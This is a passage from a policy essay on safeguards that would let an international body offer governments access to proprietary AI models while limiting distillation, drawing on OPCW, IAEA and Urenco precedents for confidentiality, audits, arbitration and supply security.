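This calculation is only illustrative, because a token from a clinical note is much less useful to a copier than a token of R1's data. About three quarters of R1's examples were reasoning problems with the full working, which members would not see. DeepSeek also chose the problems and discarded wrong answers, whereas a million clinical notes would mostly repeat the same few tasks. DeepSeek also started from a model it had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 2,000 times as much text. A week of transcripts might be enough to train a good note-writing model, but not one that rivals the leading general models.

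Even so, quotas alone would fail. To keep the members' pool below 6.4 billion tokens for a year, the body could allow only about 17,500 requests a day, or 350 per ministry, which one large hospital could use up in a morning.

A quota also covers only the requests that pass through the body. CNAS points out that a copier can query the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so each company sees only part of the campaign. A dishonest ministry could use the body as another route. A quota also doesn't protect text that has already left the developer's computers, such as the conversations with Claude that some intermediaries kept.

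The body therefore needs rules about what members keep. A hospital has to keep each clinical note in the patient's record, but it doesn't have to store the note with the request that produced it in a file that a training program can read. The hospital's software could file the note and delete the paired log within a day. Someone who broke in once would then get at most one day's pairs, about a billion tokens across all the members, instead of a year's 365 billion.

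Deleting the logs would not stop a ministry that copied its own log every evening. It would also destroy evidence that investigators might need if a note harmed a patient. An encrypted archive that opens only when the hospital and the international body both agree would preserve that evidence, but only audits could catch deliberate copying.

### Rules for members and staff

Each doctor could sign in with a hospital identity, so anyone who suddenly asked for 5,000 mathematics problems would stand out. The body could replace names with numbers before passing requests to the developer. The developer would see which ministry and numbered user had sent each request, and could look for suspicious patterns without learning who anyone was.

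Auditors may not need to read patients' records either. Bluemke and colleagues describe methods that let an outside auditor run chosen tests, such as a search for signs of fraud, on private data and see only the results, with proof that the tests ran correctly. Such a test could show whether a ministry had exported its logs in bulk, though it would miss a copy made outside the audited system.

The body's own staff could also leak secrets. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar problem, because its inspectors visit factories whose owners have trade secrets. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires every job description to specify what confidential information the post requires. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory. Inspectors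 may not record anything they happen to notice that is unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

An AI body could adopt nearly all of this and also send the notice to the developer. It would also have to bar staff from moving straight to a rival developer, which the annex does not do. An engineer who had seen how one company adapts its models could use that knowledge at another without taking any documents. A one-year bar on full pay might be enough. Five years would be too long, because models become outdated within months and few good engineers would accept it.

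California law makes most such bans unenforceable, so the body might do better to hold back part of an employee's pay until the year is over. The OPCW's confidentiality policy is a partial precedent. It lets the Director-General strip former staff who break the rules of financial entitlements, including those from the OPCW's provident fund (OPCW, 2017).

The body could also make copying less valuable by delaying members' access to new models. Suppose the best free model is eight months behind the best proprietary one. If members waited eight months, copying a model would offer little advantage over downloading a free one, but members would gain little too, apart from not having to run the model themselves. A wait of three or four months would let the developer sell to its best-paying customers first and still give members something better than the free models.

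Someone must also check that the body follows its own rules. Belfield proposes an international agency that would both spread the benefits of AI and monitor compliance with safeguards. If governments judged such an agency by how many hospitals it served, its staff would have a reason to overlook breaches. The OPCW separates the people who audit confidentiality from those who carry out the confidentiality rules, and an AI body could do the same.

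### Suspension and compensation

A developer may never be able to prove that somebody trained another model on its model's answers. Under the OPCW's policy, mishandling information is a violation if it creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nobody discloses anything. An AI body could likewise punish a ministry for keeping a forbidden archive of transcripts, without having to find a model trained on it.

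The OPCW's procedures would be too slow, however. The Director-General must investigate every breach that a member government alleges, and can suspend an employee once there is enough evidence for a case. If a government appears responsible, he can only propose immediate action to the Executive Council, a committee of member states. An investigation may run for three months before he owes the parties a progress report. In that time, at a billion tokens a day, members of the AI body would collect about 90 billion tokens.

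The AI body would need the power to suspend general access within hours and hold a hearing within days. It could keep the narrow services running in the meantime, so that patients did not suffer for an official's misconduct. This is a practical reason to keep the two kinds of access separate from the start.

Compensation is the weakest part of the OPCW's system. Its annex says the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, and its policy leaves compensation to governments. A developer risking $2 billion to earn $10 million, as in the clinical-notes example, would be unlikely to accept that. With good safeguards, its expected loss in that example was $2 million a year, which the ten ministries could cover by each paying $200,000 a year for insurance. But those payments would take a thousand years to add up to $2 billion, so either governments would have to guarantee the rest or the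 developer would have to accept a limit on compensation. If the limit were $200 million, the developer would bear nine tenths of the loss.

Fixed penalties for breaches that are easy to prove would be more practical. For example, a ministry might owe $1 million for each forbidden archive. That would not make up for a copied model, but it would give the ministry a reason to delete its logs.

### Why immunity calls for arbitration

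A developer that wanted compensation might be unable to sue for it, because international organisations generally have immunity from national courts. This immunity stops host countries from using their courts to control the organisations. The United Nations, for example, cannot be sued unless it waives its immunity, but the 1946 convention that grants this immunity also requires the UN to provide another way to settle contract disputes.

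American courts are somewhat more open to suits against international organisations. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that organisations relying on the general American immunity statute have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. But a treaty can grant an organisation more immunity, so a developer could not count on getting its case heard.

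The body, the developer and every member government should therefore agree to binding arbitration before anyone gets access. The governments have to sign because they have immunity too, and a ministry is at least as likely as the body's staff to leak something. A developer that wins an arbitration might still not be paid, because under the UN convention even a waiver of immunity does not allow the organisation's assets to be seized. A deposit with an independent bank, which would pay out on the arbitrators' order, would avoid that problem.

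The OPCW's arrangement shows what can go wrong when states don't consent to binding decisions in advance. Its Confidentiality Commission has 20 members, four from each of five regions, and first tries to mediate. If mediation fails, it writes a non-binding report. It can issue a binding decision only between two states that have both explicitly agreed to one. A company cannot bring a case itself and has to persuade its government to act. Under such rules, a government whose ministry had copied a model could avoid a binding decision by withholding its consent.

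An OPCW employee can lose immunity only after a serious breach for which investigators have established both personal responsibility and damage. An AI developer would struggle to show damage from a leaked training method, because a rival could say it developed the method independently. The AI body's rules should therefore let it waive immunity for deliberate disclosure without proof of damage.

### What the inspectorates' rules can't cover

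The IAEA, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, makes a similar promise of secrecy. Paragraph 5 of its model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, requires it to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The IAEA's agreement with Iran repeats this rule and allows the agency to give specific information to its governing board and to staff who need it for their duties.

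American rules go further by letting a company ask the NRC, the country's nuclear regulator, not to send sensitive information to the IAEA. The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the American commitment to cooperate with the IAEA. If it agrees to the request, it picks a place where the IAEA can examine the information instead. An AI developer could similarly let the AI body's auditors read its security plans in the developer's offices and take away only their conclusions.

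These precedents are useful for staff and auditors but much less so for members. An inspectorate collects information from companies to check what they are doing, and can do its job better by asking for less. The AI body would supply a product, and a ministry with more patients would need more of it. Knowing how a factory stores its chemicals also does little to help anyone build a rival factory, whereas a model's answers can be used to train a rival model.

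Bargaining power also differs, since chemical companies have to admit inspectors when their governments have joined the treaty, but AI developers could refuse to join the body or could leave it. The texts contain the two inspectorates' promise but don't show how often their staff have kept it.

Governments that receive confidential material from the OPCW must, on request, explain how they handle it and name the people who have received it. An AI body could similarly require each ministry to keep a register of everyone who can open the body's transcripts.

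### Urenco's sealed centrifuges

The nuclear industry has more experience of supplying a product while keeping the technology secret. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Countries that export nuclear goods have therefore agreed, in guidelines published by the IAEA (2012), to "exercise a policy of restraint" in transferring sensitive facilities and technology. A country with a nuclear power station can still buy enriched uranium without owning centrifuges.

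Urenco, which Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom founded in 1971, had nearly 30 per cent of the uranium enrichment market in 2012 (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013, *Would Urenco’s Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*). A separate company, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), owns the secret centrifuge technology. The plants that use the centrifuges are "black boxes", meaning that the firms running them don't have access to the technology inside. ETC has made a few exceptions, sharing limited information with regulators who need to know that a plant is safe and with people who build the centrifuges. Sealed AI hardware would need similar exceptions for safety inspectors and repair staff.

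Urenco has a plant near Eunice, New Mexico. A 1992 agreement between the United States and the three founding governments set the conditions for bringing the technology into the country (Congressional Research Service, 2014). A later agreement, Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen de Regering van de Verenigde Staten van Amerika* (2011), covers any further American plants that use ETC's centrifuges. It permits only peaceful uses and restricts classified information to people with security clearance. The United States may send technology from Britain, Germany or the Netherlands back only to those three countries, and French technology back only to France. The United States also needs European consent to give classified information less protection than the Europeans gave it. An agreement to run a model abroad could copy these terms almost word for word.

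The European Commission required, on competition grounds, that ETC's shareholders give its managers no commercial data. An international body dealing with several AI developers would need a similar barrier so that one developer couldn't use the body to learn another's prices or plans.

The comparison fails for distillation, because a buyer cannot learn how to build a centrifuge from enriched uranium but can use a model's answers to help build another model. Sealing the machine therefore protects nearly everything Urenco needs to hide, but only part of what an AI developer needs to hide. Urenco also developed the centrifuges and owned half of ETC when Hibbs and Rengifo wrote, which gave it a stake in keeping the secret that a health ministry running a sealed model would not have.

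Urenco's worst known leak came from inside the industry. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs that Pakistan, Libya and Iran later used in secret nuclear programmes. The governments tightened security afterwards. The theft is a reason for an AI body to put as much effort into preventing leaks by its own staff and contractors as into preventing leaks by its members.

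### What national AI institutes should share

Governments have institutes that test leading models, including the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. These institutes learn things about unreleased models that other countries would like to know. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes a way to decide what the two institutes should pass to an international network of similar bodies. The two institutes would ask whether the information contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak would help someone build stronger models or misuse existing ones.

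Thurnherr proposes that institutes share testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute by default. Sharing these carries little risk and saves other countries from repeating the work. The institutes would decide case by case whether to share early research, forecasts, detailed testing methods and the results of tests once a model is on sale. Detailed testing methods need this case-by-case decision because they may include ways to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

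The institutes would not give model weights, access to unreleased models or pre-release test results to the network, though they might share some of these with a trusted ally. Both institutes relied largely on companies' goodwill when Thurnherr wrote, and a company that saw its secrets spread might stop cooperating. If governments could compel companies to provide the information, the institutes would have less to lose by sharing it.

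This proposal holds back some of the most useful information. If a test showed that a model invented drug doses, hospitals planning to adopt the model would want to know before its release. An institute could share only its conclusion that the model was not ready for clinical use, and keep the test and detailed scores to itself. Such a warning is a finished result, so an international body could pass it on to every member with little risk to the developer. Countries should still run some tests of their own, because Thurnherr warns that they might all miss the same problem if they relied on shared methods.

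### Members with their own AI companies

Some members would be home to the supplier's competitors, such as Mistral in France. A French ministry with general access could pass its transcripts to Mistral, and the supplier might see only ordinary work by French officials.

A company in Paris can already open an ordinary account with an American developer, so an international body would increase the risk of copying only if ministries' accounts were easier to exploit than ordinary ones. A ministry that had signed an arbitration agreement, accepted audits and come to depend on the service would have more to lose than an ordinary customer. The danger is greater in countries where a developer sells nothing. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, for example, so an account for a Chinese ministry would create a lawful means of access that does not exist today.

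The body could reserve general access for places where auditors can work freely, and offer members elsewhere finished results and narrow services. This would insult those members less than exclusion would, and still give them some benefit. But a supplier's government might object to a rival country getting even a diagnostic tool.

### If one government cuts off supply

The safeguards so far protect the developer from the members, but the members also need protection against losing access. A government could order its companies to stop serving the body, and no contract would prevent that. Buying from three developers would not help if all three were American.

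Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods covered by the nuclear exporters' rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He considers this an advantage because a few companies are easier to regulate, but it is a weakness for a country that depends on them. Urenco's arrangements are not reassuring either. Its three founding governments must agree on major decisions, which protects the technology well but means that a customer who wants a new plant has to satisfy all three.

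The body could reduce the harm from withdrawn access by choosing forms of access that are hard to take back. Nobody can withdraw a finished drug design once it has been shared. A developer could also distil one ability, such as reading chest X-rays, into a small model and let members keep the weights. This model would lack most of the original's other abilities, so a leak would do the developer little harm. Hospitals could also keep using it after a political dispute.

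The body could keep an open-weight model ready on its own computers as a backup for general access. Its answers would be worse, and a hospital that had never practised switching to it might find that its software no longer worked. The body should therefore make members use the backup for a day or two each year.

### Whether narrow services are enough

There are good reasons not to offer narrow services alone. A collection of diagnostic tools would disappoint a country that had hoped to build an AI industry, and people outside the country would decide which of its problems the tools addressed.

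But the people who design a service need much broader access than the people who use it. Suppose the body gave general access to 50 engineers from member countries, who each sent 200 requests a day while building new tools. At 1,000 tokens an answer, they would receive 10 million tokens a day and take 640 days to collect 6.4 billion. The body could get to know 50 engineers far better than it could thousands of doctors. Once a tool worked, the doctors would get it and the engineers would start on another.

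Carefully chosen answers can help someone copy a model even if they total far fewer than billions of tokens, so the engineers would still need supervision. Each tool might take months to build, and some work can't be done with a purpose-built tool. A lawyer drafting a new statute or a scientist following up a strange result cannot list the questions in advance. Those users would need general access, and the body would have to decide whether each group was small enough to supervise closely.
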